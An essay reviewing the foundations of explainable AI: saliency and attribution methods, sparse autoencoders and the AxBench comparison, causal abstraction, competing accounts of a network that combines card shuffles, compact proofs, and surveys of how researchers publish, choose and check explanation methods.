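The methods with better theoretical grounding don't consistently perform better. Grad-CAM has the best record across both tests, although it wasn't derived from axioms. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments with SHAP and Integrated Gradients suggest the same conclusion.

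These results are weaker evidence against axioms than they seem, because none of the tests measures what the axioms guarantee. Integrated Gradients, for example, satisfies completeness even in a network with random weights. The results do count against assuming that a method finds the important pixels because it satisfies the axioms, which many users assume without noticing.

Mathematical analysis predicted the experimental results much better when it described how a method behaves in an actual network. Nie and colleagues' theorem implies that Guided Backpropagation maps will hardly depend on the class, and Sixt and colleagues' analysis implies that methods which pass back only positive relevance will be insensitive to the later layers. Experiments confirmed both defects. The theory behind Deep Taylor Decomposition did not predict the second.

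PatternAttribution shows that a method can succeed in one setting and fail in another. It multiplies each weight by the activation pattern, which gives scores of 1 and 0 in the bonus example, so it ignores the suppressor as intended. In deep networks, repeating this step through many layers made the maps insensitive to later layers. A developer who had tested the method only on linear data would have missed this problem, because the method had a theory behind it and scored perfectly on that data.

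A defect that matters in one setting may also be harmless in another. Sixt and colleagues accept that insensitivity to later layers might not matter much for brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, because small local features predict the disease and the rest of the scan contains no conflicting evidence. They would not accept this for a photograph that contains both a cat and a dog.

Yona and Greenfeld suggest comparing methods separately for each task, on partly artificial data for which the researchers know the answer. A bank could train a copy of its model on records in which it has decided which columns affect repayment, and check whether a method's scores reflect that decision. The records should include difficult cases found in the bank's real data, such as columns that duplicate or correct one another. Chaszczewicz warns that even then, the method that best recovers a known answer on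 constructed data won't necessarily do best on real data.

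## Evidence from inside language models and other networks

Attribution methods score a model's inputs, while mechanistic interpretability tries to describe what the network does between input and output. Moshkovitz and colleagues aim their complaint about ad hoc methods mainly at explanations meant to help users, not at scientific research on a model's internals. But a scientific account of a mechanism can be ad hoc too. Mechanistic interpretability draws mainly on two pieces of theory: a hypothesis about how networks store concepts, which underlies sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and a formal definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm.

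### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

For each fragment of text, every layer of a language model produces a list of activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers, and few of them mean anything individually. An SAE rewrites the list as a much longer list of feature strengths, perhaps 16,000, most of which are zero. Each feature has a direction, which is a list of 2,304 numbers. Multiplying each active feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results should give back the original activations.

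Training adjusts the SAE to minimise

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature strengths

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features. The user chooses λ, which sets how much sparsity matters.

Suppose the activations are two numbers, and the model represents "French" by the direction (1, 0) and "food" by (0, 1). A text about French food then produces (1, 1). An SAE with these two directions can reconstruct it exactly with two features of strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the SAE can learn a third direction, halfway between the others, one feature of strength 1.41 also reconstructs it exactly, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "French food" feature, although the model represents only "French" and "food".

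The width of the dictionary affects which concepts an SAE finds. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues showed this in real SAEs in 2025. They used a second, smaller SAE to break down the features of a large one. It split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Sparsity is also a free parameter. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, used a λ of 0.00086 in one experiment and 0.00032 in another. Newer architectures replace the penalty with a different rule. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature. When k = 2, the merged feature "French food" and the two separate features both reconstruct the text exactly, so a TopK SAE doesn't favor either. When k = 1, only the merged feature reconstructs the text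 exactly.

The features an SAE finds depend even on the random numbers that start its training. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained large SAEs on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing just the starting point, and found that only about 30% of the features were shared.

### The hypothesis behind SAEs

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on the hypothesis that a network stores concepts as directions in the space of its activations, and that only a few concepts are active at a time. The second part explains how a network can store more concepts than that space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

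For example, three concepts can share two numbers if their directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a concept's strength, we project the activations onto its direction and count negative results as zero. If only the first concept is active, at strength 1, the projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so we correctly read 1, 0 and 0. If two concepts are active at strength 1, we read 0.5 for each instead of 1. If all three are, they cancel out and we read 0 for each. The scheme works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

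The evidence that concepts are directions is fairly good. For many concepts, a single direction separates texts that contain the concept from texts that don't, and adding that direction to the activations changes what the model writes. There are exceptions. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions.

The evidence for sparsity is less direct. Much of it comes from SAEs, which can reconstruct activations quite well from a few features, but they are trained to do that. Even if both parts of the hypothesis are true, an SAE may not find the directions the model uses. The "French food" feature, for example, appeared in a model that satisfied the hypothesis perfectly. So SAEs have a stated theory, but it doesn't fully justify the training procedure, and experiments have to show how much that matters.

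### Simple baselines on AxBench

If SAE features are the model's own concepts, they should be good for detecting a concept in a text and for steering, which means changing the model's activations so that it writes about the concept. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models, and the model began to mention the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

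*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in the larger Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published labels for SAE features of these models, and another language model wrote texts containing each one.

One of the rival methods, difference in means, averages the activations for 72 texts with the concept, subtracts the average for 72 texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. The rivals also included prompting, which tells the model to write about the concept, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning (further training of the model) that takes little compute. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues devised, learns a single direction for both detection and steering.

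| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The detection figure is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the bridge scores zero.

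SAEs did badly at both tasks, but the two SAE rows show that the labels were part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the 144 training texts to pick the best feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering didn't improve. A feature that responds to a concept may have little influence on whether the model writes about it.

The detection test also seems rather easy, because counting words scored 0.914 without using the model. Wu and colleagues attribute this score to statistical quirks in texts written by a language model. Although Integrated Gradients is based on axioms, it scored only 0.426, which is worse than guessing.

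The comparison put SAEs at a disadvantage because most of the other methods learned from labelled examples of each concept and the SAEs did not. It also favoured them, because every concept came from the SAEs' own labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that those labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas, so a better labelling system might have produced better scores.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025 on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team wanted a detector that would still work on requests unlike those in its training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations, beat classifiers built on SAE features. Training new SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then made basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept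 them as a tool.

### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomisation test for saliency maps to SAEs. They took several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the learned weights with random numbers of similar size. Then they trained SAEs on both versions.

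The study used a common automated test to measure how interpretable the features were. One language model writes an explanation of a feature from texts that activate it. A model is then given texts with certain words marked and uses only the explanation to predict whether the marks show where the feature is active. For the largest model in the study, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained one. The SAEs also often reconstructed activations from the random and trained networks with similar accuracy.

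The test can detect failure. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh random input every time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent meaning, the scores fell to about the level of guessing. The random networks' scores stayed above that level because the same word always produced the same input. Many of their features responded to a particular word, and a feature that responds to the word "Tuesday", for example, is easy to explain accurately.

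Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained models but not the random networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if those layers handled more abstract ideas. Among the smallest models, the random networks also scored worse than the trained ones, and an earlier study of one-layer models had found a clear difference between trained and random networks.

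The experiment therefore discredits the usual scores more than it discredits SAEs. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network can preserve sparse patterns already present in language, and an SAE may describe this accurately. But a high average score is no longer evidence that an SAE has found what the model learned.

### Replies from defenders of SAEs

Some defenders of SAEs think the critics tested them for the wrong use. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are suited to discovering unknown concepts, and that people who already know which concept they want should use another method. To compute a difference in means, someone must first name the concept and collect examples. With an SAE, researchers can find signs that a model distinguishes two kinds of request that nobody had thought to separate. This seems right to me, but it means that SAEs produce hypotheses,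 which researchers then need to test by other means.

Other defenders blame the choice of features. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found in 2025 that the features that respond to a concept are often not the ones that make a model write about it. Steering improved two- to threefold when they discarded features with little effect on the output.

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), the most direct reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen report that SAEs come close to LoRA on the benchmark when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. In the original tests, SAEs scored 0.165, LoRA 0.615 and prompting 0.894, so this is a large improvement but still short of prompting. The result confirms that SAE dictionaries contain more useful directions than AxBench found. However, the procedure needs labelled data, as competing methods do, so SAEs lose one of their main advantages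 for this task.

Jørgensen and Hansen also present evidence that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering, contrary to earlier work. This fits the theory less well, because it suggests that SAE features can be useful without the property that was supposed to make them the right ones.

### Causal abstraction

SAEs supply candidate parts, but explaining a network also requires describing what the parts do together. The leading proposal for testing such descriptions is causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2021 and later developed into a general theory. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

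Suppose a bank's network takes an applicant's income, savings and debt and outputs income + savings − debt. An analyst thinks the network first adds income and savings, and that a certain group of units holds this sum. Her evidence so far is that she can read the sum from those units, but the network might never use it.

To find out, she performs an *interchange intervention*. She runs the network on two applicants:

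- Ann has an income of 30, savings of 10 and a debt of 5, so the output is 35.
- Bea has an income of 50, savings of 20 and a debt of 10, so the output is 60.

She then runs Ann's application again, but replaces the activations of the chosen units with those from Bea's run. The new output depends on what information those units hold.

| What the units hold | Output for Ann after the swap |
|---|---|
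| Income + savings | 70 − 5 = 65 |
| Income only | 50 + 10 − 5 = 55 |
| The final total | 60 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 35 |

An output of 65 supports her hypothesis. She repeats the swap for many pairs of applicants and reports how often the output matches the algorithm's, a rate called interchange-intervention accuracy.

This seems to be the kind of theory that explanation methods need, because it defines a correct explanation and gives a test that a false one can fail. In practice, networks rarely store a quantity in a neat group of units. Researchers therefore allow a map that re-expresses the activations in other coordinates, usually by a rotation, and they swap one of the new coordinates. A computer searches for the map that gives the highest accuracy.

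### How a formal theory can permit too much

Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm depends on which maps between the two are allowed. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. They also did this in practice with language models whose weights were random. The models couldn't complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary, yet an algorithm for this task reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy when mapped onto them.

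If every applicant produces a different pattern of activations, a complicated enough map can identify the applicant from the pattern and look up whatever value the algorithm would have at that step. After a swap, it can output a pattern that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. The map then computes the algorithm itself, and we learn nothing about the network. Sixt and Landgraf found the same weakness in Deep Taylor Decomposition, where a free choice of root points could justify any explanation.

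Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple maps, such as rotations. The test is then informative again, but it also assumes that networks store quantities along straight directions, which is the linear part of the hypothesis behind SAEs. Causal abstraction doesn't include this assumption or a way to determine when it holds, so a claim that an algorithm "matches" a network means little unless researchers also state which kind of map they allowed.

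Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that a network can have many valid explanations even by strict standards. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as "exactly one of the two inputs is on", so that a computer could check every possible explanation. They tried the two usual strategies. When they found circuits first and then interpreted them, several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour, and one circuit had several interpretations. When they chose an algorithm first and then looked for it in the network, several algorithms passed the causal tests.

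More than one explanation can fit the same network. If a network contains two copies of a circuit and either is enough, two researchers can name different copies and both be right about the network's behaviour. Similarly, a unit that adds two yes-or-no inputs has the value 0, 1 or 2. It computes "or" if we call it "on" at 1 or 2, but "and" if we call it "on" only at 2.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if the one we have lets us predict and control the network. This is reasonable when the explanations are compatible, as with the unit that adds, where both descriptions follow from the fact that it adds. It is less reassuring when researchers disagree about whether a network performs a certain calculation at all.

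### Two accounts of how a network combines shuffles

That happened with a network small enough for researchers to inspect every weight. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network takes two shuffles as input and outputs the single shuffle equivalent to doing both in order. It has one hidden layer of ReLU units and learns to do this almost perfectly across all 14,400 pairs.

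*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle by a matrix (a square table of numbers) so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two shuffles. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer.

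Addition on a 12-hour clock works the same way with matrices that represent rotations. To find 5 + 4, the network would give each hour c a score of 2 × cos(30° × (5 + 4 − c)). The score is 2 for 9 o'clock, 1.73 for 10 o'clock and −2 for 3 o'clock, so the network would answer 9. Earlier researchers had found a procedure of this kind in networks that add. Chughtai and colleagues called it seemingly ad hoc because it relied on trigonometric identities, and showed that it was a special case of their own procedure.

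Two patterns predicted by the theory accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. Replacing the relevant activity in the hidden layer with exact matrix entries reduced the network's error by 70%. Performance collapsed when the part corresponding to the main matrix product was removed.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case that tracks whether a shuffle is "odd" or "even". In their account, units detect where individual cards end up. Suppose one unit detects whether card 1 lands in position 5. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some position p, and the second moves whatever is in position q to position 5. Card 1 therefore lands in position 5 exactly when p = q.

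The unit assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible values of p, and the same numbers with the opposite sign to q. The two numbers add up to zero only if p = q. A ReLU unit also outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed to detect them. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of a card with a position, are enough to identify the combined shuffle. Mathematicians call the set of shuffles that send a given card to a given position a *coset*.

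The coset account also had good evidence. In 128 trained networks, over 99% of the units showed some sign of the coset pattern. Removing the units that didn't show it left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. Stander and colleagues also correctly predicted the effects of several interventions. They argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted the coset account equally well.

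Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then ran the same interventions on a network that could not be using cosets. It had learned to add numbers that wrap around at 53, like hours on a 53-hour clock. Cosets are built from a smaller group inside the larger one, and because 53 is prime, this group contains no useful smaller group. The table shows the accuracy of both kinds of network.

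| Change to the network | Shuffles of five cards | 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the tables for the first and second input | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The results are nearly the same, so they can't be evidence for cosets in particular. Stander and colleagues were surprised that using the absolute value reduced the network's error, since the matrix multiplication explanation didn't seem to predict this. But it also reduced the error in the 53-hour network. As with the random language models, running the test on a network for which the explanation had to be false showed that the test was weak.

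Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that both earlier groups had described individual units correctly but had missed how the units fit together. In the main case, the matrices act on five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and each shuffle rearranges the points just as it rearranges the cards. Every pair of points has at least one unit. The matrix pattern and the coset pattern both follow from this arrangement.

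The new account also explained why, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, networks learn one family of matrices much more often than another of the same size. The more common family needs a set of five points, so 25 units are enough to cover every pair. The other needs ten points and therefore 100 units.

### Compact proofs

This dispute prompted Ayonrinde and Jaburi to develop their list of explanatory virtues, on which compact proofs did best. The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues. Its premise is that if we really understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues did this in four steps:

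1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate the idealised network's margin, which is how far its score for the right answer exceeds its highest score for a wrong one.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network could reduce that margin, given how far its weights are from the ideal.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this possible reduction.

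If the ideal scores are 10 for the right answer and 7 for the best wrong one, the margin is 3. If the real network can reduce that margin by at most 2, its answer must be right. If the reduction could be as large as 4, the method proves nothing for that input, even if the network gets it right. The guaranteed accuracy therefore can't exceed the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false.

The explanation saves time in the second step. If the idealised network treats all shuffles symmetrically, its margin is the same for every pair, so one run replaces 14,400.

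| Verification method | Average guaranteed accuracy, 100 networks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| New account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average of 50.4% is misleading, because the method guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks and nothing for most of the rest. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks didn't fit their explanation. Some, for example, lacked units for certain pairs of points. Among the 55 networks without such faults, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Every network fitted the earlier descriptions of individual units, so without the proofs the researchers might not have noticed that they understood only about half of the networks.

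The guarantee of zero for the coset account is harder to interpret. A calculation based on an informal account has to use the worst case for anything the account leaves open. The coset account leaves out one set of weights, the output biases, which turned out to be large. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained networks without these biases to give the account a better chance, and the guarantee was still zero. They accept that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A low guarantee may only mean that nobody has found a good proof, although a high one that takes little time to compute is strong evidence for an explanation.

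So far the method works only for very small networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* used one-layer transformers (the type of network behind language models) that lacked most of the usual parts and had to pick the largest of several numbers. The main obstacle was the small differences between the real weights and the ideal ones. These differences have no pattern that a proof can use, so the proof must allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer, and these worst cases compound from one step of the calculation to the next. If each of ten layers could double the error, the proof would have to allow for a final error 1,024 times the original, far larger than any realistic margin.

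Accuracy is also hard to guarantee for language models, because a guarantee requires a defined right answer for every input, and most prompts don't have one. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case limits with estimates of the typical error. Such estimates might work for larger networks, but they wouldn't guarantee accuracy.

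## What researchers publish, choose and check

Most recent papers on explaining AI models propose a new method, and few define what an explanation should achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted both kinds of paper as part of their case against ad hoc methods. They also asked people who use explanation methods how they choose and check them. The paper count and the user survey both have wide margins of error, but other reviews also find that researchers seldom test explanations on people.

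### What papers claim to do

Moshkovitz and colleagues took papers from three machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They give the years as 2023 and 2024, although their table also includes ICLR 2025. They searched abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and the matching nouns, then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that were mainly about explaining models. Gemini then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the 617 selected papers, such as whether a paper claims to define explainability mathematically.

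To see whether the pattern was limited to these conferences, the researchers asked the same questions about papers from two others, CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing).

| What the paper claims | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new method is its main contribution | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| It defines explainability or interpretability formally | 11% | 0% | 4% |
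| It is mainly about mathematical theory | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| It tests faithfulness | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| It proposes a new way to measure explanations | 17% | 12% | 20% |
| It includes a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| It demonstrates a concrete benefit, such as debugging | 76% | 85% | 86% |

More papers claim to be about theory than claim to define what they explain. The researchers looked more closely and found that the theory usually concerned side issues.

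The table records what each paper claims to do. A paper that says it tests faithfulness gets a yes even if the test is poor, so 56% probably overstates how many papers test it well.

Gemini's accuracy is also uncertain. The researchers answered a sample of 25 questions and agreed with Gemini on 22 (88%), but the sample is so small that the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for rare answers. If Gemini gets 12% of answers wrong, whether the correct answer is yes or no, the 77% reported for new methods corresponds to a true figure of about 86%, while the 11% reported for formal definitions could arise even if no paper contained one. The finding that most papers present new methods is therefore much more reliable than the exact share of papers with definitions or user studies.

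The CVPR and ACL figures appear to rest on few papers. The researchers report finding 79 relevant papers at CVPR and 108 at ACL, but most of the percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of papers out of those totals. They fit totals of 26 for CVPR and 56 for ACL. If those were the real totals, the 19% of CVPR papers with a user study would be five papers.

These figures are also hard to use against post hoc methods, because only a quarter of the papers from the three main conferences claimed to be mainly about post hoc explanation, while half claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction. The published averages don't show whether the post hoc papers define their goals more or less often than the rest.

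The last row of the table shows that about three quarters of the surveyed papers claim a concrete benefit. This fits poorly with the position paper, which opens by saying that explanations rarely influence real work. One of its lead authors, Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, takes the survey to show that very few papers address applications. The complaint may still be right, because a benefit in an experiment is not the same as use in a hospital or a bank, but this survey doesn't establish it. Srinivas also supports it with a workshop that he and several colleagues organised in 2023 specifically on applications of XAI, to which few people submitted applied papers.

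### Earlier reviews of the literature

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues manually reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few convincing-looking examples that the researchers may have cherry-picked. Some 58% measured the quality of their explanations, and 22% ran a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved experts in the relevant field, so about one paper in twenty had such a study.

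The share of papers that relied on anecdote alone fell over those years, and the share with measurements rose slightly. The share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

Measuring something doesn't always help, though. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties that an explanation can have, and most of the papers with measurements covered only one or two. Of these, 73 covered just one, often *coherence*, which is agreement with what people already know or believe. The review separates coherence from correctness, its word for faithfulness, and the two can conflict. If a network recognises birds by the sky behind them, a faithful saliency map highlights the sky and scores badly on coherence, while an outline of the bird from guided backpropagation could score well. A researcher can therefore count how often explanations look right without learning anything about the model.

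User studies appeared in 22% of papers before 2021 and in 11% more recently. The choice of conferences could account for most of this difference, because the older review covered twelve conferences, including CVPR and ACL, where the newer figures are 19% and 20%. The difference is therefore not good evidence that standards have slipped.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Working with a professional librarian, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had phrases in their titles or abstracts that suggested tests on people. The team read those papers and confirmed that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had evaluated explanations with people.

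Nobody read the other 18,001 papers. Suh and colleagues searched for a word such as "user" or "human" next to a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". Their search terms did not include "study", so a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study" counts as having no user study. They acknowledge that the search may be inaccurate but say that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. The conference reviews found 11% and 22%, so an error of that size is quite possible.

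Thirteen of the 128 studies didn't report how many people took part. Many of the 128 simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. All of these reviews count such studies as human evaluation, but a faithful method and a merely persuasive one could both pass them.

Reviewers could demand better evidence. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) categorizes reviewers' complaints, which include weak theoretical justification, cherry-picked design choices and missing human evaluation. But it covers machine-learning papers in general, so we can't tell from it whether reviewers apply these standards to explanation methods. Scientists who use the methods have also begun to complain. In genomics, where researchers use explanations of trained models to find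 meaningful patterns in DNA, *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) objects that the field has no agreed way to evaluate or report the results.

### How users choose a method

For the second survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked researchers and practitioners to describe a recent project in which they had explained a model. Of the 43 people who replied, nine had used only interpretable models, so the main results cover the 34 who had used post hoc methods. Twenty-four of those 34 worked at universities and six in industry. Respondents could give several answers to each question.

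| Reason for choosing the method | Share of 34 users |
|---|---|
| Easy to implement, or well documented | 52.9% |
| Popular | 47.1% |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% |
| Easy for the end user to work with | 23.5% |

Twenty-four people had used feature attribution, and they named 16 techniques between them. Some of this variety may be sensible, because people had different data and questions. But eight of the 34 said they hadn't known which method to choose, and nine said it was unclear how to set the method's parameters.

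The table doesn't show that people prefer poorly grounded methods, because "rigorous research and testing" covers experiments as well as theory, and a popular method can be well grounded. For example, someone who installs SHAP because it is popular gets scores derived from Shapley's axioms. They also get the software's default rule for absent features, perhaps without knowing that they could choose a different one.

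*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 specialists in language processing, which also suggest that grounding has little influence. Eight had used SHAP and seven had used LIME, including some who had used both, although the two methods differ greatly in how much of their procedure follows from theory. Only four of the 15 said their methods met their goals.

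Habit may matter more in the choice of method. In *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (2025), participants had to explain a model for medical images in a way that satisfied a written policy. To explain single predictions, 85% used LIME or a related tool, Anchor, possibly because they already knew these tools. Participants generally failed to meet the policy's requirements but tended to claim that they had.

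People in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues checked their explanations in several ways:

- 15 compared them with expert knowledge.
- 13 ran sanity checks suited to the problem.
- 12 used a quantitative metric.
- 4 ran a user study.
- 8 did not check them, and 5 of these assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

The most common check is to compare explanations with expert knowledge, which tests their coherence. If a loan officer finds it odd that a high income counted against an applicant, either the explanation or the model is wrong, but her surprise doesn't show which. This matters because finding faults in the model is one of the main reasons to ask for an explanation.

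Fifteen people also said that they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues claim that practitioners ignore the available metrics because nobody has shown that they matter for real work. They may be right, but the published questions didn't cover why people avoided metrics, and some people may never have heard of them.

Most respondents were still satisfied. Fifteen said the method had helped significantly, eleven moderately, five slightly and one not at all. The researchers warn that people who like these tools may have been more willing to answer. They also cite earlier work in which data scientists were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

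Even without this bias, the sample of 34 is too small for fine comparisons. If it had been a random sample of users, the true share who care about rigorous research could be anywhere from about 17% to 46%.

### A checklist for explanation papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues turn their complaints into a five-point checklist. To illustrate it, suppose a team submits a paper on a new attribution method meant to help loan officers find applicants the bank's model wrongly refused.

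| Point | What would satisfy it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | A statement of what each score measures, such as the change in the estimate when average income replaces her own | "Human-understandable reasons", with no account of what counts as one |
| Falsifiable claims | A possible result that would refute the main claim, such as scores that stay the same when the model's weights are random | A claim that the team simply assumes |
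| Faithfulness | A test that fits the definition, such as checking the scores on a model known to ignore age | Charts that look sensible |
| Application | A decision that the scores should improve, here which refusals to review | "Helps trust" |
| Evaluation in context | Officers who see the scores find more wrongful refusals than officers who don't | Synthetic metrics alone |

Moshkovitz and colleagues say that existing papers satisfy each of the five points individually, though perhaps no single paper satisfies all five. Srinivas adds that missing some of them doesn't make a paper bad, and that the team's own papers don't always comply. He says falsifiability may be an exception, and advises researchers to consider removing any claim that nobody could easily refute.

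Evaluation in context is the most demanding requirement, because it takes real users and a real task. As a less demanding complement, the position paper proposes finding out which automatic measures predict how well people do at the task. The team could test whether officers catch more errors when similar applicants get similar scores. If they do, the team can use the stability of the scores as a stand-in for officers' performance when it compares later versions of its method. If they don't, the team has no reason to make stability a goal for this task. This approach is better than a fixed list of desirable properties, especially since Fokkema and colleagues proved that robustness can conflict with useful advice.

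The checklist also shows that Moshkovitz and colleagues use "ad hoc" in their position paper to mean lacking a clear objective or a test. None of the five points requires a derivation from axioms or a method that works on many kinds of model. The team could build its method for a single bank, include several heuristic steps, and still satisfy every point. A paper that only derived scores from axioms would satisfy little beyond the request for a definition. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite counterfactual explanations as a good example because the objective is explicit. They also want evaluations tied to particular tasks and reject a single universal benchmark. Their paper's title contrasts foundations with ad hoc methods, which could easily give the impression that they object to methods built for one purpose.

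This usage is close to the philosophers', because if researchers never say what their explanations are for, nobody can give an independent reason for any step of their method.

Several other papers make nearly the same demand:

- *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* wants every proposal for a new method to name a task that it improves, and to describe how people would use the explanation to do better at it.
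- *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) compares explanations to summary statistics. An average is useful because people know what question it answers, and papers on explanation seldom discuss what question their scores answer.
- Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, describe a refused applicant who receives a list of her 100 most important features, when a counterfactual could have told her that $200 more income would be enough. They blame a field that follows researchers' interests more than users' needs.

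These proposals leave open how to measure progress across the field. Srinivas hopes for an equivalent of the ImageNet competition, in which better scores on one set of photographs meant progress in computer vision. The position paper also lists an "ImageNet" for XAI among its open problems. This seems to conflict with the task-specific evaluation it favors, because the best method for finding wrongful refusals may be useless for advising applicants. The impossibility theorems also suggest that a single competition would not suit every task. Separate competitions for each kind of question seem more realistic.

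### Three objections

The position paper appeared at ICML in July 2026, and nobody seems to have published a reply yet. The paper itself discusses three objections.

Some people think the field is too young for foundations. They argue that many existing methods are misleading, so theorists who refine them may be wasting their time and might do better to drop the bad ones and try new ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that foundations are goals and tests that any future method would have to meet, not necessarily theorems about existing methods. The history of Deep Taylor Decomposition supports both sides, because the theory took a lot of effort and a simple test exposed the method's defect. Researchers can write down such a test before inventing a method, even without a mature theory.

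Others defend quick, informal work because it helps people now. The position paper argues that careful foundations may bring larger and more lasting gains, but it offers little evidence for this prediction, and its own survey found that 26 of 34 users had got at least moderate help from existing methods. A stronger reply is that quick gains also need measuring. Without a test on a defined task, a developer can't tell whether a new method has helped or has only made people feel better informed. AxBench found that simple baselines steered language models better than SAEs did, and this required only a stated task and a comparison, not a new theory of explanation. Developers can follow most of the checklist and still work fast. Writing down what a score should measure takes a few minutes, although a good user study takes much longer.

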